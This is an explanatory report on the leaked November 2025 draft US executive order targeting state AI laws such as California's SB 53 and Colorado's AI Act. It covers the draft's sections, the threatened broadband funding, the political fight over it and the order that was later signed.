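# The leaked November 2025 draft order against state AI laws: its text, its shelving and the order that was signed

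## What the draft order said and how it became public

In November 2025 several news outlets obtained a draft executive order on state artificial intelligence laws. The six-page draft was dated 19 November and titled "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". It would have had the Justice Department sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department withhold broadband money from states whose laws it judged too onerous. The White House put the draft on hold within days. On 11 December President Donald Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14365.

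### The laws and the money at stake

An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it cannot by itself cancel a state law. Preemption, the displacement of state law by valid federal law, normally requires an act of Congress or a rule that an agency has issued with authority from Congress. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, a commentary for the research institute LawAI, pointed out that the draft order did not purport to preempt anything by decree. The draft relied on what a president does control, chiefly the federal government's lawyers and the terms of its grants.

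The draft order singled out two states. One was California, where Governor Gavin Newsom had signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) described it as the country's first safety law for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and said it would take effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the enacted text, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such a model must publish a transparency report when they release it and report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

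Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, and only California's attorney general can sue to collect it. The law does not let the state block a model's release. It also preempts any city or county rule on the same subject that dates from 2025 or later.

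The Colorado AI Act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), deals with more everyday harms. It applies to AI systems that make, or weigh heavily in, "consequential decisions" about Colorado residents, such as who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Companies that build or use such systems must take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. A company using one must also assess its effects at least once a year, tell people when it is in use, and offer an appeal after an adverse decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Legislators had already postponed the original start date of 1 February 2026, so when the draft order leaked, no company yet had to comply with either state's law.

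The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program, or BEAD, is a $42.45 billion grant scheme that Congress created in 2021 to extend fast internet across the country. By Bullock's account, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, divided the money among 56 states and territories in June 2023. Two years later it restructured the programme and withdrew its approval for all the states' planned uses of the money except building networks. The money that had been allotted to states but that they could no longer spend, known as non-deployment funds, came to more than $21 billion by Bullock's estimate, about half of the total.

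Republicans in Congress had already tried to use BEAD against state AI laws, in an attempt known as the moratorium. The Center for American Progress traces its path through the 2025 budget bill in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*. The House version would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with an exception for criminal law. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas brought a nearly identical text to the Senate without the exception. The bill was moving through reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the Senate's usual 60-vote threshold but restricts provisions with little bearing on the budget. When the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the moratorium more closely to BEAD.

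The amount a state could lose varied between versions. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the idea, thought one revision probably applied to the entire BEAD programme. Bullock read the final drafts as endangering only the BEAD money of states that chose to take a share of $500 million in new funding. Cruz then agreed a five-year compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, but she turned against it, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the bill.

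The opposition was less solid than that margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to strike the moratorium, as Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws* (2025) noted. The Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, blamed its defeat on bad drafting and reconciliation rules, and warned that many senators might still support a ban in another form.

### The week of the leak

Another attempt to preempt state AI laws was under way by mid-November. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise wanted to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025) named David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, as leading the effort with Scalise.

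Trump joined in on Tuesday 18 November, writing on his social network, Truth Social, that the country must have "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". He also accused some states of trying to build "DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion) into AI models. Duball reports in *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* that Trump had made no direct public statement of this kind during the summer's fight.

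The draft order surfaced the next day in reports by The Information, Reuters and Semafor. *Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws* (Godoy and Freifeld, 2025), an early bulletin timed at 4.49 pm, covers the lawsuits and the broadband money in three paragraphs. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, then published the full text, so lawyers and state officials no longer had to rely on reporters' extracts. *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption* (Matrice Jacobine, 2025) linked to it on an online forum the same day.

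It is hard to tell to what extent the White House intended the draft to become public. The copy behind FedScoop's *Trump appears to ready executive order on state AI law preemption* was marked "deliberative" and "predecisional", labels usually given to documents an administration expects to keep internal. But Hendrix (2025), in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, wrote that the administration had circulated the text and was gauging the reaction. Officials told several outlets that talk of executive orders before an announcement was "speculation". Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* cautioned that the text was still in flux.

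Even so, the draft looked close to final. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that on Thursday 20 November Politico's sources expected Trump to sign it as soon as the following day, but he did not sign it that Friday.

### The case against the states

The draft order has nine sections. Section 1 sets out the order's purpose and would have had no legal effect, according to Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order*. The section's argument is that the United States is in a race with adversaries, that its companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win, and that state legislatures have introduced over 1,000 AI bills. *Draft Executive Order Seeks to Short-Circuit AI State Regulation* (2025), a note to clients from the law firm Crowell & Moring, put the number adopted only in the scores.

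The draft order called California's SB 53 "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk". The last phrase appears in SB 53's findings, in a passage about a future in which models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier might become dangerous and need a further law. The drafters were roughly right about the legislature's motive but quoted the wrong passage. A few lines earlier, the legislators expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced systems and named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

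The drafters' treatment of Colorado's Act is harder to excuse. They wrote that it "may even force AI models to embed DEI in their programming" and that models might have to give untrue answers to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination reads "unlawful differential treatment or impact". The drafters left out "unlawful", which limits the definition to treatment that the law already forbids. Without that word, any difference in outcomes between groups would seem to count. The Act also permits, but does not require, the use of AI solely to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity. It is debatable whether a duty of care against biased outcomes would push companies to adjust what their systems produce, but the drafters did not make that argument.

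The draft attributed both laws to unnamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gotten its regulator to serve its interests, so the accusation is that someone was using fear of AI to obtain self-serving rules. The draft said the result was a patchwork that forces companies to comply with "the lowest common denominator". The phrase is odd here because the complaint is that the strictest states set the rules for everyone. Section 2 states the policy as American dominance in AI through "a minimally burdensome, uniform national policy framework".

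### Who had to do what

Sections 3 to 8 contain the instructions. None would have banned a state law outright (Roll Call, *Trump pledges executive action to counter state AI laws*, 2025).

| Section | Who had to act | Task | Deadline | Needs an earlier step? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney General | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | 30 days | No |
| 4 | Secretary of Commerce | Publish an evaluation listing objectionable state AI laws | 90 days | No |
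| 5(a) | Secretary of Commerce, through the head of NTIA | Declare states with listed laws ineligible for non-deployment funds | 90 days | Yes, the section 4 list |
| 5(b) | All agencies with discretionary grants | Assess whether they may attach conditions about AI laws | "Immediate steps", no end date | Not to begin |
| 6 | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | 90 days after the list appears | Yes, the section 4 list |
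| 7 | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Issue a policy statement on "truthful outputs" | 90 days | No |
| 8 | Sacks and the White House legislative director | Recommend a preemption bill | None | No |

The task force was to have the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. Its lawyers could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful on any other ground in the judgment of the Attorney General, Pam Bondi. The first argument relies on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden trade between states. Bondi could sue without waiting for the Commerce Department's list. She could also have sued without the order, since Public Citizen found that section 3 gave the Justice Department no new authority. The section did add a permanent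 staff dedicated to these challenges.

Commerce's list mattered more because money depended on it. The draft required the Secretary to identify state laws that conflicted with the order's policy, along with laws to refer to the task force. At a minimum, the list had to include laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may compel developers or deployers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or any other part of the Constitution. Crowell & Moring found no definition of a "burdensome" law and no test for a truthful output. Alexei Klestoff, a lawyer at ZwillGen, told Duball he was struck by how little the draft explained about how any state law requires false results.

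Under section 5(a), a state with a listed law would lose its non-deployment funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", even if it did not enforce the listed law. This part of the text gave the state no way to get the money back. Commerce's notice would also have to describe how fragmented state AI rules threaten broadband construction, so the drafters had settled that conclusion before the department looked into it.

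Section 5(b) was looser and could have affected far more money. It would have required agencies to determine whether they could make discretionary grants conditional on a state not enacting a conflicting AI law. A state that already had such a law could sign a "binding agreement" not to enforce it in any year in which it took the money. Discretionary grants are those an agency has some freedom to award, unlike fixed programmes such as Medicaid, and Bullock estimated that they make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion a year that Washington gives to state and local governments. The draft went further than the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, according to FedScoop, had suggested withholding only "AI-related Federal funding" from states with burdensome rules.

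The remaining sections aimed to replace the states' rules with federal ones. They would have required the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast companies, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Bullock thought the targets were SB 53 and a similar New York bill, the RAISE Act. The drafters cited no statute that gives the FCC power over AI developers.

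The draft order required the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the FTC Act's ban on deceiving consumers overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's true answers. The reasoning was that a company could obey such a law only by deceiving its customers, so the federal ban must prevail. Bullock believed the argument was new and that its main target was Colorado's Act.

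Only Section 8 was aimed at Congress, which can preempt state law directly. Reuters' *Trump considering executive order to preempt state AI laws* (2025) reported that Sacks and James Braid, the legislative director, would write the recommendation. Sacks had a role in five of the six operative sections, all except the one on grants. Section 9 is standard language that requires agencies to act within existing law and preserves their current powers.

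### A state with a law like SB 53

If Trump had signed the draft on Friday 21 November, Bondi would have had her task force by 21 December. That same week, it could have sued a state that had copied SB 53 word for word.

It would more probably have waited for the Commerce Department's list, which was due by 19 February 2026. The Secretary could easily have found a reason to include the law. Section 4 measures state laws against the policy in section 1, which condemns California's version by name. A law that makes companies publish risk assessments is also an obvious candidate for the First Amendment category. The draft order gave the state no hearing before its law was listed and no procedure for getting the law removed afterwards.

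The lawsuit and the funding restrictions would then have proceeded separately. The task force would have had to file in federal court and persuade a judge. Commerce's BEAD notice, due the same day as the list, would have made the state ineligible for its non-deployment funds without a court ruling. At the next round of discretionary grants, other agencies might then have required the state to sign an agreement not to enforce the law that year in order to receive funding, if they had concluded that they could. Filing a lawsuit would have been enough to allow that condition, because section 5(b) also covers laws the task force has only challenged.

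The FCC would have acted last. If Commerce had used its full 90 days, the commission would have had until 20 May to open its proceeding. The state's disclosure rules would have remained unless the commission then adopted a standard that survived in court. Crowell & Moring advised that state laws would probably stay in force in the meantime, even while federal suits were pending. AI companies would therefore have kept filing safety reports with the state after it lost its broadband money for requiring them.

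## Who wanted state laws overridden and who objected

The White House, Scalise and Cruz in Congress, and several large technology firms pushed to override state AI laws. Most Democrats opposed the effort, as did many Republicans, including governors who otherwise supported Trump's plans for AI.

### The patchwork argument

Sacks made the administration's case in a post on X on 8 December, three days before the signing. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group that campaigns against online censorship, reproduced much of it. Sacks wrote that when a company develops a model in one state, trains it in a second and runs it in a third, that is "clearly interstate commerce", which the Constitution reserves for the federal government. He counted over a thousand state bills and predicted 50 regimes that would often contradict each other. The trading site Webull carried a passage in which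 he said the result would be "50 different AI models for 50 different states". He also said that smaller start-ups would suffer most and that China would "race ahead".

Sacks also objected on ideological grounds to efforts by California, Colorado and Illinois to penalise "algorithmic discrimination". He blamed that kind of meddling for "black George Washington", a reference to historically inaccurate images from Google's Gemini model. The example does little to support his complaint, because Gemini produced those images when Colorado's Act was still years from taking effect.

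At the signing, Trump said that companies could forget it if they needed "50 different approvals from 50 different states", and that a single "hostile actor" could stop them (Northey and Clark, 2025, *Trump goes to war with states over AI*). He was describing a licensing system, which neither of the laws named in the draft order creates.

Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had pressed for preemption, according to Reuters' *White House pauses executive order that would seek to preempt state laws*. Bloomberg's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) described the signed order as the culmination of months of lobbying led by those three. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had warned that state laws could overwhelm a young industry. Marc Andreessen, the venture firm's co-founder, wrote in a post quoted in NBC News'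 *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts* that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer."

The policy staff at his firm, a16z, made a more careful version of the argument. In the discussion *Who Regulates AI?*, they would let states police harmful uses of AI, such as fraud, but leave rules about how companies build models to Congress. Their guest Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, compared this to letting California set its own speed limits but not redesign car engines. In Governing's *States Plan to Continue Regulating AI, Despite Trump's Order* (2025), Frazier argued that companies can't afford to tailor their products to each state, so one state's rules for building models become everyone's. That is a serious argument, because voters in Montana would be affected by rules from a California government they have no say in electing.

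The argument is about a small number of laws, though, and the figure of 1,000 bills obscures this. Frazier himself told a16z that the "vast majority" of roughly 1,100 bills were narrow and dealt with local concerns. Most bills also fail. Northey and Clark cite a National Conference of State Legislatures count of about 100 new laws in 38 states by July 2025, and Governing counted 159 laws in 46 states for the whole year. Those laws include rules on chatbots and on disclosing AI in political advertisements, which have little to do with how a company trains a model.

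Complaints about compliance costs are more common than estimates of them. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate of around $20,000 per company in the first year for a California rule on automated decisions similar to Colorado's. That sum would be negligible for Google but might matter to a start-up facing a different version of the rule in each of several states. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs New York University's Center on Technology Policy, told Governing that existing research suggests regulatory uncertainty hinders innovation more than complicated rules do. If so, a federal campaign of lawsuits with unknown targets could also hinder innovation by adding to that uncertainty.

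### The charge of regulatory capture

The draft order did not identify the "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", but Sacks had used almost the same words about the AI developer Anthropic five weeks earlier. On 14 October, responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, he wrote that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes him as calling it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". The resemblance is too close to be an accident, and Anthropic had endorsed SB 53.

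Sacks contends that Anthropic can easily follow the strict rules it seeks, while start-ups and makers of open-source models can't. He was still making this charge in August 2026, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive gave a fuller answer a week after Sacks's post, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He wrote that Anthropic preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, but had opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal alternative. He said the company backed SB 53 because AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, and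 that damaging start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. He thought selling American chips to China was a far greater danger than one state law.

Amodei's best evidence was SB 53's revenue threshold. He said that the law exempts companies with under $500 million in yearly revenue and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He slightly overstated the exemption, which covers the law's safety plan requirement but not its reporting duties. Even so, a start-up that builds products on another company's model has no reporting duties under the law, so the complaint that state laws crush start-ups fits SB 53 poorly. It fits Colorado's Act better, since that law also covers ordinary businesses that use AI to hire or lend.

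Anthropic's motives are still unclear, because a rule for large developers could suit one of them better than its rivals. But those rivals spoke favorably of SB 53 in public. OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and Meta called the law "a positive step". Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, quotes both remarks in a letter opposing the draft order.

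### Republicans against preemption

Seventeen Republican governors had objected in June 2025, while the moratorium was still in the budget bill. In a letter to Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, the Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill and endorsed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, but opposed suspending state protections for ten years while waiting for "some as-yet-unwritten regulations to come from Congress". They cited modest laws from conservative states. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required companies to disclose when someone is interacting with AI. Both states' governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders and Spencer Cox, signed the letter.

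Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida did not sign, but in November he became one of the most outspoken opponents. Hours after Trump called for a federal standard, DeSantis wrote that preemption "takes away our sovereignty" and that putting it in the defence bill was "an insult to voters", according to NBC News. Sanders also opposed the revived effort, Duball reported. In December DeSantis said that an executive order can't preempt state legislation. He conceded that Congress could, but said it had only tried to impose a ten-year block on the states without proposing any rules of its own, which he called "an AI amnesty".

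Sacks aimed one reply at conservatives in his 8 December post. Republican states want to protect their residents from biased AI, he wrote, but their laws will have "limited effectiveness when Blue States like California have the most market power". His argument implies that conservatives who fear California's influence over AI should want Washington to set the rules. MRC Free Speech America noted that a future Democratic administration could turn the same federal rules against conservatives.

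Child safety was a harder issue for Sacks because many of the laws that Republicans were proudest of protect children. Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025) quotes his promise at the signing that the administration would leave those laws alone: "Kid safety, we're going to protect." A critic who had spoken with governors' offices the week before responded on the National Education Policy Center's site that the signed order mentions child safety only in connection with the bill that Sacks was to recommend to Congress. The order does not exempt child-safety laws from its other provisions. The critic also thought Sacks had deliberately misinformed Republican governors about this.

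DeSantis continued preparing an "AI Bill of Rights" with parental controls, privacy rules and limits on using a person's likeness without consent. He told reporters that his proposals were consistent with the signed order and that Florida had a right to pass them in any case. Cox said on the morning of the signing that he preferred an alternative order that left state laws alone. That night, Bloomberg still counted Sanders and DeSantis among the Republican governors at odds with Trump.

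The populists were angrier, and they directed their anger at the technology industry. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with an influential podcast, complained that someone seeking "a license to do nails up here on Capitol Hill" faced more regulation than the most powerful AI companies. After the signing, he said Sacks was "completely" misleading the president, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri attributed the revived proposal to industry lobbying. He also worried about jobs and had described AI as "against the working man, his liberty and his worth".

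Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia objected on principle, writing that states must keep the right to regulate AI "and anything else for the benefit of their state" and that "Federalism must be preserved." Taken literally, that rules out even a good federal law, a position the governors' letter had not taken.

### Democrats, state officials and consumer groups

Democrats shared the governors' concern about children and scams but focused more on discrimination and work. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey of Massachusetts warned that preemption could stop states from tackling deepfakes, rising electricity prices, biased algorithms and dangerous workplace technology, and called it "a massive giveaway to Big Tech". Senator Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota called the draft order "unlawful". She also criticized its threat to high-speed internet in rural communities, an awkward feature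 for a Republican president. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York, who had the RAISE Act awaiting her decision, accused the White House of trying to "shield big corporations".

Newsom's response on signing day was more personal: Trump and Sacks "aren't making policy — they're running a con", he said in the Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation*. His office also countered that California has 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies, and that the Bay Area drew 51 per cent of the American AI start-up funding tracked by the finance platform Carta in the year to mid-2025. The figures show that AI companies like California, but they are little evidence of SB 53's effect, since Newsom signed it after that period ended.

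Much of the organised opposition targeted Congress, which might still have passed preemption through the NDAA. State lawmakers and attorneys general wrote their November letters after the White House had put the draft order on hold. MacKenzie announced the lawmakers' letter for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*. The figure in the title is too high, because the 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent he lists add up to 280. The lawmakers came from 43 states and argued that constituents were already bringing them complaints about AI.

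The attorneys general similarly argued that broad preemption would leave states unable to respond quickly to new kinds of harm, and they pointed to laws against deepfakes, deceptive election material and rent-setting by algorithm. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general opposes federal ban* lists signers from 32 states, three territories and the District of Columbia. The states include Idaho, Louisiana, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah, whose governors had signed the June letter.

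The National Conference of State Legislatures condemned efforts to override state AI laws through either legislation or executive action, and its leaders called for "partnership, not preemption", according to MLex's *NCSL says US federal effort to override, restrict state AI regulation wrong* (2025). NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers, opposed any order that would take away states' authority to enforce AI laws. After Trump signed the order, both groups joined the Council of State Governments and two associations of cities in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework*, which asked him to reconsider and to set up a working group with the states.

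| Date | Who wrote | Addressed to | What they opposed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June 2025 | 17 Republican governors | Leaders of Congress | Moratorium in the budget bill | Republican governors |
| 20 November 2025 | National Conference of State Legislatures | Public statement | Preemption by order or by statute | MLex |
| November 2025 | State chief information officers | The administration | An executive order | NASCIO |
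| 24 November 2025 | 280 state lawmakers | Congress | Preemption in the NDAA | MacKenzie |
| 25 November 2025 | 36 attorneys general | Leaders of Congress | A federal moratorium | National Association of Attorneys General |
| 26 November 2025 | About 80 House Democrats | Leaders of Congress | The NDAA plan and the draft order | Matsui |
| After the signing | Five state and local government associations | The president | The signed order | NASCIO |

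Consumer groups also pressed Congress. Demand Progress' *AI Executive Order a Giveaway to David Sacks & Big Tech* (2025) mentions a coalition of more than 250 organisations that the group had led against preemption.

### Which should come first

Unlike most Democrats, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, supported federal preemption of state AI laws. When he signed the Colorado AI Act in 2024, he wrote a letter urging the federal government to preempt laws of its kind. A year later he supported the ten-year moratorium proposed by House Republicans, though he would have preferred a shorter one, according to Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado wrestles with how to regulate AI in business decisions* (2025). His office told the Reason Foundation that he wanted state laws preempted "for several years to give Congress time to figure this out". Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025) reported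 that after Trump signed the order, Polis still favoured a national framework but hoped the state could fix its own law in 2026.

Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general and also a Democrat, agreed with Polis on almost everything except the sequence. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he conceded that a patchwork of state laws imposes "unnecessary and burdensome costs" and that Colorado's law needed work. He would accept federal preemption in most areas if Congress first passed a protective standard that state attorneys general could enforce. Until then, he thought, broad preemption would be a mistake. He also promised to sue if Trump adopted the draft order.

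The two men disagreed about the central question in this dispute, which is whether the federal government may remove state laws before it has a national standard. Many people on both sides said they wanted such a standard.

Like Weiser, some conservatives objected. Jipping and Malcolm, legal scholars at the conservative Heritage Foundation, wrote in *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far* that a national AI policy should respect federalism "rather than further impairing it", and looked to legislation to settle where federal rules take precedence. Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, offered to work with Trump on the federal framework. *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, from the Washington foreign policy institute CSIS, criticised the administration for moving against state laws well before a durable federal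 framework existed.

Those who would remove state laws first reply that the gap in federal law is irrelevant. If only Congress may set rules for a national market, its failure to act does not give states the power to do so. Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers argue this in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, and Frazier agrees. Whether the Constitution limits states in this way is a question for the courts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, gave a more practical defence in Nextgov/FCW's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*. He said Congress was "such a dysfunctional mess" that the White House had to see how much it could do alone.

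Thierer's premise that Congress is too dysfunctional to pass a standard also supports his opponents' case, because removing state laws could then leave companies with no AI-specific rules for years. Danielle Davis of the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies told Duball that the Justice Department normally steps in when Congress has set a clear federal standard, but that under the draft order it would be "using litigation to create one".

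After the signing, Sacks said the lawsuits were meant for the most burdensome state laws and called Colorado's "probably the most excessive". Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York. Even this narrower aim was still unacceptable to opponents such as the National Conference of State Legislatures, which rejected preemption by any route.

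### What the polls asked

Opponents often cited a YouGov poll of 1,000 people that the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, commissioned and published on 21 November. YouGov asked respondents what they thought of Congress using a military spending bill to stop states from regulating AI. Fifty-seven per cent were opposed, 19 per cent were in favour and 24 per cent were unsure.

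| Group | Oppose | Support | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Trump voters | 43% | 25% | 32% |
| Harris voters | 70% | 14% | not stated |
| Aged 18 to 34 | 61% | 22% | not stated |

The institute advertised "majorities across parties", but its figure for Trump voters was 43 per cent, which is only a plurality. It was not a neutral sponsor, since it had publicly warned against preemption several times, as Toscano and Stone (2026) acknowledge in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*. The question's wording probably also increased opposition, since some people may dislike slipping unrelated measures into a military bill whatever they think of AI. The question did not mention a federal standard, so the poll doesn't show how many people would accept preemption if Congress passed one first.

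The institute's next survey, published in January 2026, used a different polling company and left out the military bill. Nationally, 62 per cent of voters said states should be free to regulate the use of AI in businesses and at home. Toscano and Stone also tested quotations without naming the speakers. Forty-four per cent agreed with Hawley's line about the working man. For a remark by Sacks about clearing away red tape to help American companies win, 35 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed.

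## Why the order was put on hold and what changed before it was signed

Two unnamed sources told Reuters on Friday 21 November that the White House had put the draft order on hold. The White House had no comment. Trump signed a separate order on AI the following week, but it concerned the national laboratories' work on AI and did not address state laws.

### From the pause to the signing

During the pause, Republican leaders in Congress kept trying to add preemption to the NDAA. Axios' *Republicans ready new proposal to block state AI laws* (2025) described several proposals circulating on 20 November. One would have copied the language of California's new AI law, which the draft order had attacked a day earlier, into federal law. The leaders of the Armed Services committees were wary of adding any of the proposals to a must-pass bill. Roll Call reported that Senator Mike Rounds, a South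 Dakota Republican, preferred to let state laws stand at least until a national standard existed. He also doubted that the White House could do much beyond urging Congress to act.

The attempt failed in the first week of December. On 2 December Scalise told reporters that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, though Republicans were still looking at other places, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Negotiators released the compromise bill without preemption on 7 December.

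Rumours that Trump would sign the order after all began on Wednesday 3 December. Two days later, Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025) cited three sources who said it was under consideration again but did not know whether the text would be the same. On Monday 8 December, Trump wrote on Truth Social, "I will be doing a ONE RULE Executive Order this week". He did not explain whether the one rule would be a federal standard or just an attack on the states' rules.

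Trump signed the order in the Oval Office on Thursday 11 December, with Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick looking on. The Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) records that he began speaking at 6.05 pm.

### Explanations for the pause

The White House never gave a reason for the delay, so every explanation relies on unnamed sources or on the timing.

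Public backlash is the most obvious explanation for the delay, but it alone can't explain why Trump waited in November and signed the order on 11 December. Morrison Foerster (2025), a law firm, told clients that the draft was delayed "amid opposition from many in Congress", including Republicans. Bannon devoted part of his Friday show to the draft, and Greene had attacked it the day before. But DeSantis and Sanders had objected to preemption before the draft leaked, so the White House must have expected some opposition. The critics were also just as angry when Trump signed the order.

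A second account concerns opposition to Sacks inside the executive branch. Nguyen's *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* (The Verge, November 2025) described an informal alliance against him. It supposedly joined officials left over from the Biden administration, who wanted to regulate technology companies or break them up, with hard-right Trump appointees who distrusted the industry. Her source, a technology policy adviser "close to the White House", called the draft "definitely a consolidation" of Sacks's power. *What the leaked AI executive order tells us*, a newsletter from the same outlet, suggested that the leak was "possibly a sign" that someone in the administration loathed him. This is decent evidence that Sacks had enemies, but neither piece connects them to the decision to wait.

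Nguyen's case also depends on how much power the draft gave Sacks. She wrote that the draft contained orders to agency heads "in every section" and that all of them would have to consult him. She was wrong about section 5, on funding, which does not mention him. He would still have influenced the broadband money indirectly, because Commerce had to consult him on the list of objectionable laws. But other agencies could have reviewed their discretionary grants, which were worth much more, without consulting him.

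The draft would have required the Justice and Commerce departments to consult three other White House officials as well as Sacks. Only the chairmen of the FCC and FTC would have had to consult Sacks alone. Nguyen counted the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy among the bodies shut out. The draft did not name the office, but one of the three officials was Michael Kratsios, the president's assistant for science and technology, who also ran it.

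The signed order gave Sacks slightly more power than the draft did, which suggests that worry about his power did not cause the delay. Section 5(b) requires agencies to review their grants "in consultation with the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto", which was Sacks's title. Nguyen's description therefore fits the signed order better than the draft she was writing about.

The dates best fit the explanation that the White House held the order to let Congress try to pass preemption first. House Republican leaders had reportedly urged it to delay the order while they worked on the defence bill (the NDAA). Nguyen, in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*, noted that the draft came out during those negotiations, which required agreement from both parties. The draft also revived the threat to broadband grants that some Republicans had resisted that summer. The White House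 shelved it three days after Trump endorsed the NDAA plan, and word that it was coming back emerged a day after Scalise conceded defeat. Bloomberg wrote that the White House "pivoted" to the order after failing to get preemption into the defence bill.

The backlash could have contributed to the delay even if this explanation is right. Legislators' anger gave Trump a good reason to wait while he needed their votes, but a weaker one after the NDAA attempt collapsed. That is probably what happened, though this is an inference. When Nguyen asked the White House press office for comment in November, it refused to speak on the record and kept asking her to name her sources.

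### The bargaining in December

Opponents had about a week to change the order or stop it. Two people familiar with the White House told Nguyen that Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, had the best chance of talking him out of signing. Even supporters of preemption were lobbying their contacts, because they thought such an aggressive order would be politically disastrous. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed preemption, saw a similar division among technology companies. He thought experienced lobbyists at firms such as Google and Microsoft understood what was achievable, while Sacks and Andreessen would not compromise.

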